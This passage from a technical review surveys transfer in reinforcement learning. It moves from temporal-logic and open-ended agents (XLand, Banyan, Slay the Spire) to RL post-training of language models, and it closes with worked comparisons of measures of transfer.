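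*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) partly removes this limit by describing events with parameters. "At position x" is one kind of event for every value of x, and a small network turns x into the description given to the policy. If an agent in the corridor had practised "at position x" for many cells, the printer in cell 8 would only be a new value of x. The method raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97% in the paper's hardest environment. However, each kind of event needs its own detector and the kinds stay fixed, so an agent that has never carried anything cannot follow an instruction to deliver a parcel.

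Changes to the world itself have received less attention. Guo and colleagues made the zones larger and more numerous, which lowered every method's success, though GenZ-LTL's stayed highest. Pannacci and colleagues explicitly assume that the effects of actions stay the same. StructLTL's agents had trained with the purple zones in its test, so those zones do not count as a change of rules. If someone introduced that rule after training, an agent told to visit purple and green would have no reason to go to green first, because the formula does not show that green zones can disappear.

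## Training on many varied tasks in sequence

Agents that follow formulas need someone to write the formulas. The alternative is to train one network on tasks that vary as widely as possible, so that it learns what they have in common without anyone naming the subtasks or specifying how they fit together. The drawback is that the network's knowledge is in its weights, so nobody can check before a new task whether it has the necessary skill. LTL-Transfer allows this check by comparing labels.

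### Varied tasks and frozen weights

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates the maps and the goals. A goal joins simple relations with "and" and "or", such as "hold a purple sphere and stand near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The agent earns a reward at every moment when the goal is true, so relations joined by "and" must hold at the same time, and a goal cannot specify the order in which to achieve them.

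With its weights frozen, the final agent earned at least some reward on every task in the held-out test set that a human could solve. It also played capture the flag, which it had not seen in training. It failed some hand-made tasks, including one in which it fell into a chasm with no way out. The training maps never contained such traps.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules to XLand and hid some of them from the agent. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they came close together. The agent had several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, but its weights stayed fixed. It tried out combinations and improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on held-out tasks than agents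 of the same size trained on 200 million. People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but the agent could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) train an agent on hundreds of tasks from several domains. The agent also adapts from memory, and they report gains on held-out tasks. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the idea to a language model.

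Some researchers also let a broadly trained agent continue learning on a new task. Stooke and colleagues trained theirs for another 100 million steps, about half an hour of computing, on each of several hand-made tasks. Its average reward rose from 39% to 77% of a generous upper limit, while agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached 9%.

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage in a two-dimensional physics world, where the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one and avoid a red one. In one task, a car has to drive away from the goal to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained on this task alone for a billion steps never reached the goal. An agent trained on varied tasks reached it about 5% of the time before any training on it, which was enough for a little further training to make it reliable. Varied training turned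 failure into success in this way on only 2 of 74 hand-made tasks, and on another task the broadly trained agent learned more slowly than one trained from scratch.

### What meta-reinforcement learning assumes

The Adaptive Agents Team used *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which training produces a way of learning instead of a single fixed behaviour. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe two nested loops. The inner loop adapts to one task over H episodes. The outer loop adjusts the inner one to maximise

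the average, over tasks drawn from p, of G(K+1) + … + G(H),

where p is the distribution of training tasks, G(h) is the return in episode h, and K is the number of episodes the agent may use for free exploration. The average runs over p, so nothing in this objective rewards adapting well to a task that p cannot produce. In practice, the training tasks often differ only in a few parameters.

Suppose every training task hides a coffee machine in cells 5 to 10 of the corridor, and the agent starts in cell 3. The best strategy it can learn is to walk right until it gets a reward and remember the place. This strategy still works if the corridor is longer and the machine is in cell 13. If the machine is in cell 0, the agent searches in the wrong direction and does worse than one that moves at random. Beck and colleagues make the same point with goals on a semicircle, where the learned search still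 helps on a larger semicircle but hurts on the opposite one. A task with two errands would cause a different problem, because no training task continued after the first reward.

How well the agent handles an unfamiliar task depends on how it adapts. In some methods, a network with memory does all the adapting, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) notes that this learned procedure is not guaranteed to work on unfamiliar tasks. Other methods learn starting weights and then adapt by ordinary gradient steps, which can in principle correct for poor starting weights given enough data.

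Gradient steps can also fail in practice. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests MAML, a well-known method of this kind, on the simple problem of moving to a point on a plane. Slightly shifting the area from which training goals were drawn ruined MAML's performance after one gradient step. MAML failed to generalise even when the training goals covered the whole test area.

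*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds on the error when training and test distributions differ, and relates these bounds to the return an agent loses. The bounds can't be applied to a hand-written list of tasks, because such a list doesn't define a distribution.

*Scaling to Adapt* (November 2026) tests a frozen network on new combinations of familiar rules and on a new rule. The network predicts the next state of a grid world from examples of recent moves, and it was trained on the world's rules only one at a time. On unseen pairs of those rules, its accuracy rose from 31.6% without examples to 69.3% with 256. When the new rule was a gate that blocks horizontal movement, the examples also raised overall accuracy, but they lowered it in cases where the gate should have stopped the move. The network often predicted motion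 through the gate.

### How Banyan varies a task

None of this shows what happens when an agent keeps updating its weights while the pool of tasks changes repeatedly. Seth and colleagues built Banyan, the grid world of combinable objects introduced earlier, to study that question. Each task takes place on a 6-by-6 grid, and a tree gives the recipe for the goal object. The tree's leaves are the objects on the map, and each higher node is an object the agent makes by combining or transforming the ones below. The tree's depth is the length of its longest path from leaf to goal. At depth 1, the goal object is already on the map and the agent only has to pick it up.

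The agent sees the map and a description of the goal object, but never the tree. It has to learn which combinations lead to the goal. Some wrong combinations destroy an object it needs and end the episode with a penalty.

Suppose the recipe is "combine two objects, then transform the result". The same two steps in the same order work on any map and with any objects. The recipe "transform one object, then combine it with the other" has a different tree shape, so the old order of steps fails.

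Seth and colleagues measure forward transfer by the *transfer gap* at each change of distribution:

gap(i) = success at the start of distribution i − success at the end of distribution i−1.

An agent that ends one distribution with 80% success and begins the next with 30% has a gap of −0.5. A gap of zero means that the agent loses nothing, but an agent that does poorly on both distributions can also have a gap of zero, so interpreting the gap also requires the success rate. The success rate is an average over depths 1 to 6, so an agent that solved every task up to depth 5 and none at depth 6 would score 0.83.

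### One change of distribution

The first experiments used two distributions, with 100 million training steps on each. Seth and colleagues varied one property of the first distribution at a time, using 1 to 10,000 maps, 1 to 10,000 object sets, or 1 to 256 tree shapes. The second distribution always contained held-out examples of the same kind, with 10,000 maps or object sets, or 256 tree shapes.

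The gap approached zero as variety increased, for all three properties and for two quite different algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can move it. Parallelised Q-network (PQN) is a form of Q-learning that trains a neural network on many copies of the environment at once. PQN's value estimates also had smaller errors on the initial data from the second distribution when the first distribution had been more varied.

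Agents that had started with more tree shapes also did much better on the first distribution after training on the second, whereas more maps or object sets made no visible difference. Seth and colleagues attribute this to the order of steps the agent has to learn, which is the same for every map and object set with a given tree but changes with each new shape.

Transfer was weaker in a second environment, where the agent pushes a point around a plane and brings objects to a station that merges them. Increasing the number of object sets from 1 to 1,000 only reduced the gap from about 0.95 to 0.5.

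These results count as transfer to a different structure because the trees in the second distribution were new. But both distributions covered the same depths, so the experiments do not test whether agents can handle longer recipes than they have practised. The rules for combining objects also stayed the same.

### Ten distributions in a row

Seth and colleagues then trained PPO agents on ten distributions in sequence, without resetting anything in between. They varied maps and tree shapes together. With 16 variants of each, a distribution had 256 combinations of a map and a deepest-level tree, and with 256 of each, it had 65,536. No map or depth-6 tree shape appeared in more than one distribution.

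With 16 variants, success at the end of each distribution climbed from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256, it was about 0.77 on the first, 0.79 on the third and 0.81 on the tenth. The gap at each change was close to zero, so the agent began every distribution where it had left off and then hardly improved. Beyond 16 variants, more variety always led to a lower final score:

| Variants of maps and of tree shapes | Success at the end of the tenth distribution |
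|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.81 |

Meanwhile, the agent with 256 variants kept improving on the first distribution, which it no longer practised, and its success there rose from 0.77 to 0.93 by the end of the sequence. It therefore did better on tasks it had last practised 900 million steps earlier than on tasks it had just trained on. General skill alone would have raised both scores, so the agent must also have kept something specific to the first distribution that it failed to acquire for the tenth.

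### Remedies that failed

Seth and colleagues tried five changes, each aimed at a different possible cause:

| Change | How it works |
|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Replaces a few little-used units at a time, to counter loss of plasticity (a network's declining ability to learn) |
| Replay | Adds 20% more training steps, spent on an earlier distribution |
| Separate output heads | Gives each distribution its own final layer for choosing actions |
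| Larger networks | Tests 16 combinations of widths, up to 2,048 units of memory and 8,192 in the output layers |
| Transformer | Replaces the recurrent memory with attention over the previous 128 steps |

None of them restored continued improvement at high variety. Separate heads made matters worse. Success dropped to about 0.1 at every change because the new head was untrained, and the improvement on the first distribution disappeared. That improvement seems to depend on all distributions sharing the layer that chooses actions.

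The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, whose randomly generated physics tasks have no recipe trees. Each of ten distributions contained up to 65,536 tasks. Agents trained on an intermediate number of tasks kept improving from one distribution to the next, while agents trained on the most tasks levelled off. Agents trained on 256 tasks per distribution forgot much of the first distribution, while those trained on 65,536 got better at it. Success rates were lower throughout than in Banyan.

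### Why learning might level off

Seth and colleagues conclude that the network keeps refining what all the distributions share and neglects what is specific to each new one. They suggest that this is a form of *primacy bias*, in which the features a network learns first shape everything it learns later, but they did not test this explanation. Most of the long runs used only three random seeds, and the transformer runs used five. The researchers changed one component at a time, so a combination of remedies might still work. Their networks were also tiny compared with current large models.

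The amount of practice could also matter. Every distribution lasted 100 million steps. With 16 variants, that is about 390,000 steps per combination of map and deepest tree, but with 256 it is only about 1,500. An agent might need longer to learn the details of a more varied distribution. On the first distribution, though, agents with 256 variants scored higher than those with 16, despite having less practice per combination.

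Large PPO updates may also cause learning to stall. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, argue that PPO can get stuck because each update relies on a limited sample of experience. If the policy changes too much based on a noisy sample, it bounces around a good solution without settling. When they made the updates smaller, an agent that had stopped improving immediately began to learn again. In Kinetix, agents in the standard set-up stopped improving before ten billion steps. With over a million copies of the environment running at once, 512 times as many, agents improved up to a trillion steps, and the benefit was greatest on the most varied tasks.

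In Banyan, the agents learned from 1,024 copies of the environment at a time. Seth and colleagues tuned the learning rate, but Beukman and colleagues found that tuning it cannot make up for updates that move the policy too far. Nobody has yet repeated the Banyan experiment with smaller updates or more data per update. But noisy updates would not obviously explain why the agents kept improving on the first distribution.

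Beukman and colleagues cite a study in which training on more tasks reduced loss of plasticity, though it used at most 50 Meta-World tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) attributes the usual symptoms of plasticity loss to gradient-based training, because inactive units did not accumulate in networks that learned by mutation and selection.

### When the rules themselves change

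Banyan's rules for combining objects are fixed, but a deployed agent's environment may change. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed agents through real updates to the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. They trained a separate copy of their agent, SpireZero, for each playable character, using policy updates about 20 times smaller than usual for PPO. The agents won 73% of games on average at the highest difficulty and kept improving over billions of decisions. When the researchers continued one agent's training with policy updates of the usual size, its win rate fell from 73% to between 5% and 11%.

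One game update changed 57 cards, 69 items called relics and 35 monsters. The agents' win rates fell by up to 10 percentage points, and for the character called the Ironclad, a single card caused almost all of the loss. The agents recovered within three to five hours of further training, about 3% of the experience that learning from scratch had taken, and still played the old version as well as before. Another update changed 40 cards of a different character, and the agent's win rate with that character dropped from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had recovered only 10 of the 34 lost points, no faster than it had first learned the character.

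The quick recovery involved less relearning than it seems. The Ironclad's card used to provide energy whenever the agent played it. After the update, it did so only if the agent had already removed another card from the fight in the same turn. This structural change turned a one-step action into a two-step one. Within about 35 million decisions, the agent was choosing the card half as often, and it later stopped choosing it entirely. When Wang and colleagues restored the original rule, the agent turned the card down all 156 times the game offered it. After 400 to 500 million further decisions, it was choosing the card about half as often as it originally had. Starting a task with Q-values that are too low causes the same problem.

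The agent understood the new rule, since it often played the card after the researchers made the preparatory move for it. But it seldom made that move itself. More generally, it almost never took cards that are useful only in combination with others, although strong human players often do. An independently built agent called AlphaDefect neglected these cards too, so SpireZero's design is probably not the cause.

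Wang and colleagues overcame this obstacle. In half of one agent's training games, they forced it to take every card in a family of related cards, and they excluded these forced choices from its policy updates. In its other games, the agent then began choosing the cards by itself, starting with one that works alone, then taking one that needs the first, and finally one that needs both.

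## Transfer in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They can then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes at the end, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

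Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, if two of five answers are correct, the average is 0.4, so the correct answers score 0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4. The update makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and those in answers with negative scores less likely. If all five answers are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

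Moving a language model from maths to planning changes the structure of the task. A maths problem has one result, which the model can derive in any valid way, but a planning problem needs a sequence of actions, each possible after the ones before it. Moving from games to puzzles is a similar change, because a player acts many times and sees the effect of each move, while a puzzle solver gives a single answer.

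A language model may carry written notes from one task to the next, but everything it learns in training is stored in its weights, as with the agents trained in XLand and Banyan. Training on one task changes weights that other tasks rely on, so researchers mostly measure performance on a new task before and after that training. Since the model already has a great deal of knowledge before reinforcement learning, the simplest baseline is the model at that stage, called the "untrained" model here.

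### Training on parts and training on wholes

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single steps with training on whole tasks. Their tasks use data structures, which are ways of organising data, such as lists, search trees and heaps. In a single-step task, the model might get the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2 (counting from 0) and return [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a whole task, it carries out a series of operations and returns only the final result. For example, if it then deletes the item at position 0 and inserts 5 at position 1, it returns [2, 5, 4, 3].

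One copy of each model trained only on single steps and another only on whole tasks, for the same number of updates. The training problems had 5 to 10 items or operations, and the test problems had up to 30. The whole tasks came in three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Example | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, repeated | Insertions only | More steps to get right |
| Mixed operations | Insertions and deletions in random order | Switching between skills |
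| Branching and merging | Building a segment tree | Combining results from different places |

A segment tree stores summaries of smaller and smaller stretches of a list. To build one, the model splits the list in half, summarises each half, and combines the two summaries, one of which it may have written much earlier.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model evaluated on all three tests, did only slightly better on repeated insertions after single-step training. On mixed operations, that training helped little or not at all. The difference was largest for segment trees. Both trained copies were almost perfect on the single steps, but on whole trees the copy trained on single steps hardly beat the untrained model, and its accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply on long lists. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct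 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which come from other model families, were evaluated only on the mixed-operation test and showed the same pattern.

Copies trained on whole tasks did about as well on single steps as copies trained only on single steps. The whole-task copies got more practice from the same number of updates, because a whole task contains several operations. That extra practice can't explain the segment-tree result, however, because the copy trained only on single steps had almost no errors left to correct on them.

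He and colleagues found the same difference in a small test of function calling, in which the model turns a request into instructions for other software. Training on requests that needed one call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several worked for both.

### Why mastering each step is not enough

One reason is that errors compound. A model that has a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step chain only about 82% of the time, if errors are independent and it never corrects them.

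The other reason is that whole tasks lead to situations that rarely occur in single-step practice. He and colleagues prove that

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single steps.

To find C, one takes each situation, adds up its probability at every step of the whole task, and divides the sum by its probability in single-step training. C is the largest of these ratios and is at least the number of steps.

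Suppose one situation makes up 0.1% of single-step practice but has a 10% chance of arising at each step of a 20-step task. Then C is at least 20 × 0.1 / 0.001 = 2,000. A model that always gets this situation wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.1% on single steps, but it fails about 88% of whole tasks if the steps are independent.

Branching tasks add situations that never occur in single-step training, because the model also has to choose which half to work on first. A perfect score on single steps therefore does not guarantee success on the whole task. The robot skills that Wagh and colleagues chained had a similar problem, since each was trained only from its usual starting scene.

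In the other direction, from whole tasks to single steps, the error bound does not grow with the number of steps. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the whole task, a model that fails 5% of whole tasks gets the first step wrong at most 5% of the time. This bound covers only the situations in which whole tasks begin, and it assumes that the model never corrects its own mistakes, though language models sometimes do.

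Training on whole tasks also transferred to parametric variations, such as lopsided trees and graphs with more or fewer connections, where the trained model consistently outperformed the untrained one. Tasks that needed a new skill improved only a little. For example, a model trained to build search trees from single numbers gained little on a version for points in a plane, which requires splitting a set of points by one coordinate. Direct training on that version helped far more. Gains were also small when the researchers presented familiar tasks as stories about clinic appointments or space travel, which the model had to translate back into operations on data.

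### How much composed practice a model needs

Other studies also find that a model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning, but they differ on what it needs first. Yuan and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to nest functions that transform strings, so that one function works on another's output. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this, using problems that chain several calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before.

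The model in *Select and Improve* first learned from worked solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on these chains when the worked solutions included some two-part chains, but none when they included only separate calculations, although the model could do every calculation. In the second case, the model may have failed to improve because it never completed a chain, so no answer scored higher than the others in its group.

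Once a model has some practice with combinations, longer ones seem to come more easily. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems in pairs, so that the second problem needs the answer to the first. The researchers tested models on combinations of three problems after training with or without such pairs:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained without pairs | Trained with pairs |
|---|---|---|
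| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The baseline here is strong, because those models also trained by reinforcement learning.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the shape of solutions as well as their length. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, one can make 10 as (2 + 3) × (7 − 5), which has two subtasks of equal size. One can also make 8 as 2 + (3 × (7 − 5)), where the operations must be done in order from the innermost outward. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and produced solutions of new shapes. They mastered balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on some deep, lopsided ones, especially those that nest to the right, as the second example does. Longer solutions and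 new shapes are therefore separate tests of transfer, as they were in Banyan.

*OMEGA* (2025) also found that models can learn separate skills without learning to combine them. It trained models on pairs of maths skills but left out every problem that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem needed the two together. On problems that needed a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

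### Learning to predict what an action will do

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, seems at first to contradict the finding that practising parts of a task does not teach the whole task. The team trained a model to predict what a computer environment will return after an action, such as the text a terminal shows after a command. The model makes one prediction per training example and carries out no actions. Afterwards it did better on seven benchmarks in which an agent acts over many steps. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks and from 64.5% to 67.9% on one of software repairs. It also improved on three benchmarks from areas that its prediction training did not cover, for instance from 62.3% to 71.3% on function calls.

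This result fits the explanation based on unseen situations. Each example includes the history of an interaction up to that point, so the model practises on states from the middle of long tasks. Commands also have the same effects when the task changes. When the model made explicit predictions during terminal tasks, 69.9% were correct before training and 78.3% after.

In another experiment, the team trained a model to predict terminal output only and tested its predictions in other areas. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose in all of them:

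| Area | Before | After training on terminal output |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten updates, and the scores come from a language model that also judges format and overall quality. The trained model may partly have learned to write the kind of answer that scores well. Both experiments compare the trained model only with itself before training, so they don't show whether training on prediction helps more than the same amount of other training.

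### A hundred games against a hundred maths problems

GlyphBench is a collection of more than 360 games for language models. A grid of text symbols shows the map, and the model replies with a named move. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of the games. The model's average return on new rounds of those games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

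They then tested the model on 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs, with three attempts per puzzle. It answered 63.5% correctly, compared with 56.0% for the untrained model, 62.3% for a copy trained on maths and 59.0% for a copy trained on code. The advantage of training on games over maths was 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. This interval accounts only for variation in the puzzles and answers sampled. Each kind of training was run only once, so another run might reverse such a small difference.

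The comparison is also biased towards games. The maths and code copies used the same training recipe, but each practised on only 100 fixed problems, while each game can generate unlimited new rounds. The maths copy improved quickly and then levelled off. In Banyan, greater variety in training reduced the drop at the first change of tasks, so variety could explain the advantage of games here. Training on thousands of maths problems might give a different result.

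The ranking also depends on how long an answer may be:

| Longest answer allowed (tokens) | Untrained | Trained on games | Trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 21.2% | 23.4% | Better than games |
| About 8,000 | 44.1% | 53.3% | Better than games |
| About 16,000 | 54.2% | 62.6% | No clear difference from games |
| About 32,000 | 56.0% | 63.5% | 62.3% |

Training on games also made the model's answers shorter. At the highest token limit, the average answer fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and the share of attempts that hit the limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing within the limit rather than from a new way of reasoning. Training on maths and code had a similar effect on length. If a puzzle counts as solved when any of the three attempts is right, maths training and games training score almost the same, at 74.7% and 74.2%.

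Accuracy also rose on the 23 kinds of puzzle that do not resemble games, from 48.5% to 58.1% at the 8,000-token limit. Results on tasks less similar to the training were inconclusive. Accuracy on maths contests went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On software repairs, it fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one benchmark and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, but neither change is clearly different from zero.

### The same training moves two models in opposite directions

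Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside maths, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows six of the 18:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B: before → after | Gemma-3-12B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
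| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Questions in a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The models had different makers, and the Qwen model had only learned to predict text, while the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions. Qwen's very low starting score on questions in a conversation suggests that it was at first bad at giving answers in the expected form, so part of its gain there may come from learning that form. The experiment shows that the effect of maths training depends on the starting model, but not which feature matters.

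In one tool-use example, the task was to request five facts about axolotls. The untrained Qwen model made the right call and stopped. After maths training it made the same call, but then invented further conversation and repeated the call, and the checker marked the answer wrong.

### Strategies that training favours

Cheng and colleagues explain such results with a two-stage model of reasoning, in which the language model first chooses a strategy, such as deriving a formula or trying every case, and then carries it out. Training on maths makes the language model more likely to choose strategies that solve the training problems. It also becomes more likely to choose them on a new task, to the degree that it represents the new prompt like the old ones, even if those strategies don't work there.

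The theory gives a simple result for the limit of long training with almost no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given new task, the model then uses only the strategies that training favours most, and keeps their relative frequencies unchanged. The probability of choosing a strategy that works is therefore

P(favoured and works) / P(favoured),

where both probabilities come from the model before training.

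In the following example, training favours deriving a formula and trying every case. The new task needs no formula, and a model can solve it by trying every case or by simulating it step by step. Models A and B differ only in the habits they had before training, and both carry out whichever strategy they choose without mistakes.

| Strategy | Favoured in training | Works on new task | Model A: before → after | Model B: before → after |
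|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derive a formula | Yes | No | 40% → 67% | 10% → 25% |
| Try every case | Yes | Yes | 20% → 33% | 30% → 75% |
| Simulate step by step | No | Yes | 30% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| Guess | No | No | 10% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| **Success on new task** | | | **50% → 33%** | **40% → 75%** |

Model A's score falls because it used to simulate often and now mostly derives a useless formula, while Model B's score rises because training stops it from guessing. If simulation were the only strategy that worked, both scores would fall to zero.

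To test whether strategies shift, the researchers had another language model sort the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. After training, 12.7% of answers used a strategy that did not appear in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new to the model, since a strategy with a probability of 5% has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

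The questions covered maths, code and science, but not planning or tool use, where the two models diverged. The evidence therefore shows that strategies shift, but not that the shift caused the opposite results. The theory also assumes that the model's representation of prompts is fixed and that training problems do not overlap in it. Using the theory to predict the effect on a new task requires knowing which strategies training favours on that task and which ones work.

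A model that loses a strategy during training can stop solving problems it used to solve. In one programming problem, the task is to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The untrained Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on a mixture of maths and code, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs were too slow. This loss was not visible in the average success rate on the benchmark, which the same training raised from 19.7% to 31.6%. On another problem, about switching on lamps, successes rose from 0 to 74.

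Further training may be slow to bring back a lost strategy, because a strategy that rarely appears among the sampled answers can only rarely earn a reward. SpireZero was similarly slow to return to a card it had given up.

Supervised training on 40,000 worked solutions had more severe side effects than reinforcement learning. It made the Gemma model worse on all 14 benchmarks outside maths and the Qwen model worse on ten. According to the theory, this is because reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, in proportion to how often the model already used it, while supervised training strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions. Those solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why the Qwen model was harmed less.

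### When training stops a model from looking things up

Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to prove mathematical statements with the help of a textbook. The model could view the table of contents, search the book and read sections while it worked. The researchers also trained copies of the model with other kinds of access, so this study has a stronger baseline than a comparison with an untrained model:

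| Access to the textbook | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 68.5% |
| Best-matching sections, supplied in advance | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| The section the exercise came from, supplied in advance | 60.9% | 71.0% |
| The model looks things up itself | 51.5% | 79.5% |

Looking things up went from the worst method before training to the best afterwards. Much of the gain came from better general reasoning, since the model trained with the book also scored 71.7% without it. Looking things up also did best in probability and statistics, which the training did not cover, scoring 86.7% against 81.3% for the next-best method.

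Outside maths, the benefits were small. The model's score rose from 50.2% to 51.9% on a benchmark that requires repeated searches for information, where every rival scored below the untrained model. It rose from 14.8% to 17.1% on another benchmark, which tests learning from supplied material. On the part of that benchmark that asks the model to follow a set procedure, all five trained versions scored slightly lower (14.9% to 16.4%) than the untrained model (16.6%). Kong and colleagues suggest that training on proofs rewards any valid argument, while a procedure requires exactly the prescribed steps. These differences are small, but a reordered errand tests the same ability to follow steps in a set order.

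When the reward depended only on whether the proof was correct, the share of attempts in which the model looked something up in the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%, although accuracy rose to 74.9%. This fits the account of strategy selection, since training reduced lookups that the model often did not need.

The researchers countered this with an extra reward for correct proofs that used the book, and they reduced that reward as training went on. They also had a copy of the original model judge whether each lookup was useful, and gave less credit for wasteful ones. The model then used the book in 58.4% of attempts, and accuracy reached 79.5%. The gain over the simpler reward was largest in the unfamiliar subjects, where accuracy rose from 81.5% to 86.7%.

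## Testing whether reuse helped and repairing it when it harmed

Whether games or maths gave a language model better training depended on how long its answers were allowed to be. With simpler agents, too, reuse can appear to help or harm in the same set of results, depending on the measure and the baseline.

### Measures that can disagree

Taylor and Stone describe five measures of transfer. Jumpstart is the gain in zero-shot performance. Time to threshold is the number of steps an agent needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Final performance is the level at which the agent stops improving. Total reward is the reward the agent collects during training, or the area under its learning curve. The transfer ratio is the gain in total reward divided by the total reward of an agent that learned from scratch.

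Suppose an agent that learns a task from scratch starts at 5% success, reaches 80% after 100,000 steps and ends at 90%. An agent that reuses an earlier policy starts at 40%, reaches 80% after 60,000 steps and ends at 85%, but it has already spent 200,000 steps on the old task. To calculate total reward, assume that each agent's success rate rises in a straight line to 80%, then in another straight line to its final level at step 200,000, and then stays flat.

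| Measure | From scratch | With reuse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before learning | 5% | 40% | Reuse |
| Steps to 80% success | 100,000 | 60,000 | Reuse |
| Final success | 90% | 85% | Scratch |
| Average success over 200,000 steps | 64% | 76% | Reuse |
| Average success over 1,000,000 steps | 85% | 83% | Scratch |
| Steps to 80%, including the old task | 100,000 | 260,000 | Scratch |

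The two agents have collected the same total reward after 680,000 steps, so the better choice depends on how long the agent will work on the task. The choice of threshold also matters, because the agent that learned from scratch reaches 88% after 180,000 steps and the other agent never does.

Whether to count the 200,000 earlier steps depends on why the agent took them. If it learned the old task for its own sake, they can be left out, because it would have taken them anyway. If someone chose the old task to prepare the agent for new ones, they should be counted. Reuse saves 40,000 steps on each new task, so in that case it saves steps overall only from the sixth new task onwards. Taylor and Stone found that most methods in their survey relied on a person to choose the old task but left its training time out of the comparison.

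The transfer ratio in this example is 0.19 over 200,000 steps. If every episode also paid an extra reward of 1 whatever the agent did, the ratio would fall to 0.07, although nothing about the learning had changed. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use success rates instead, and compare the gain with the room for improvement:

forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B).

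A is the average success rate during training with reuse, and B is the same average for an agent that learns from scratch. In the example, the result is 0.33 over 200,000 steps and −0.10 over a million.

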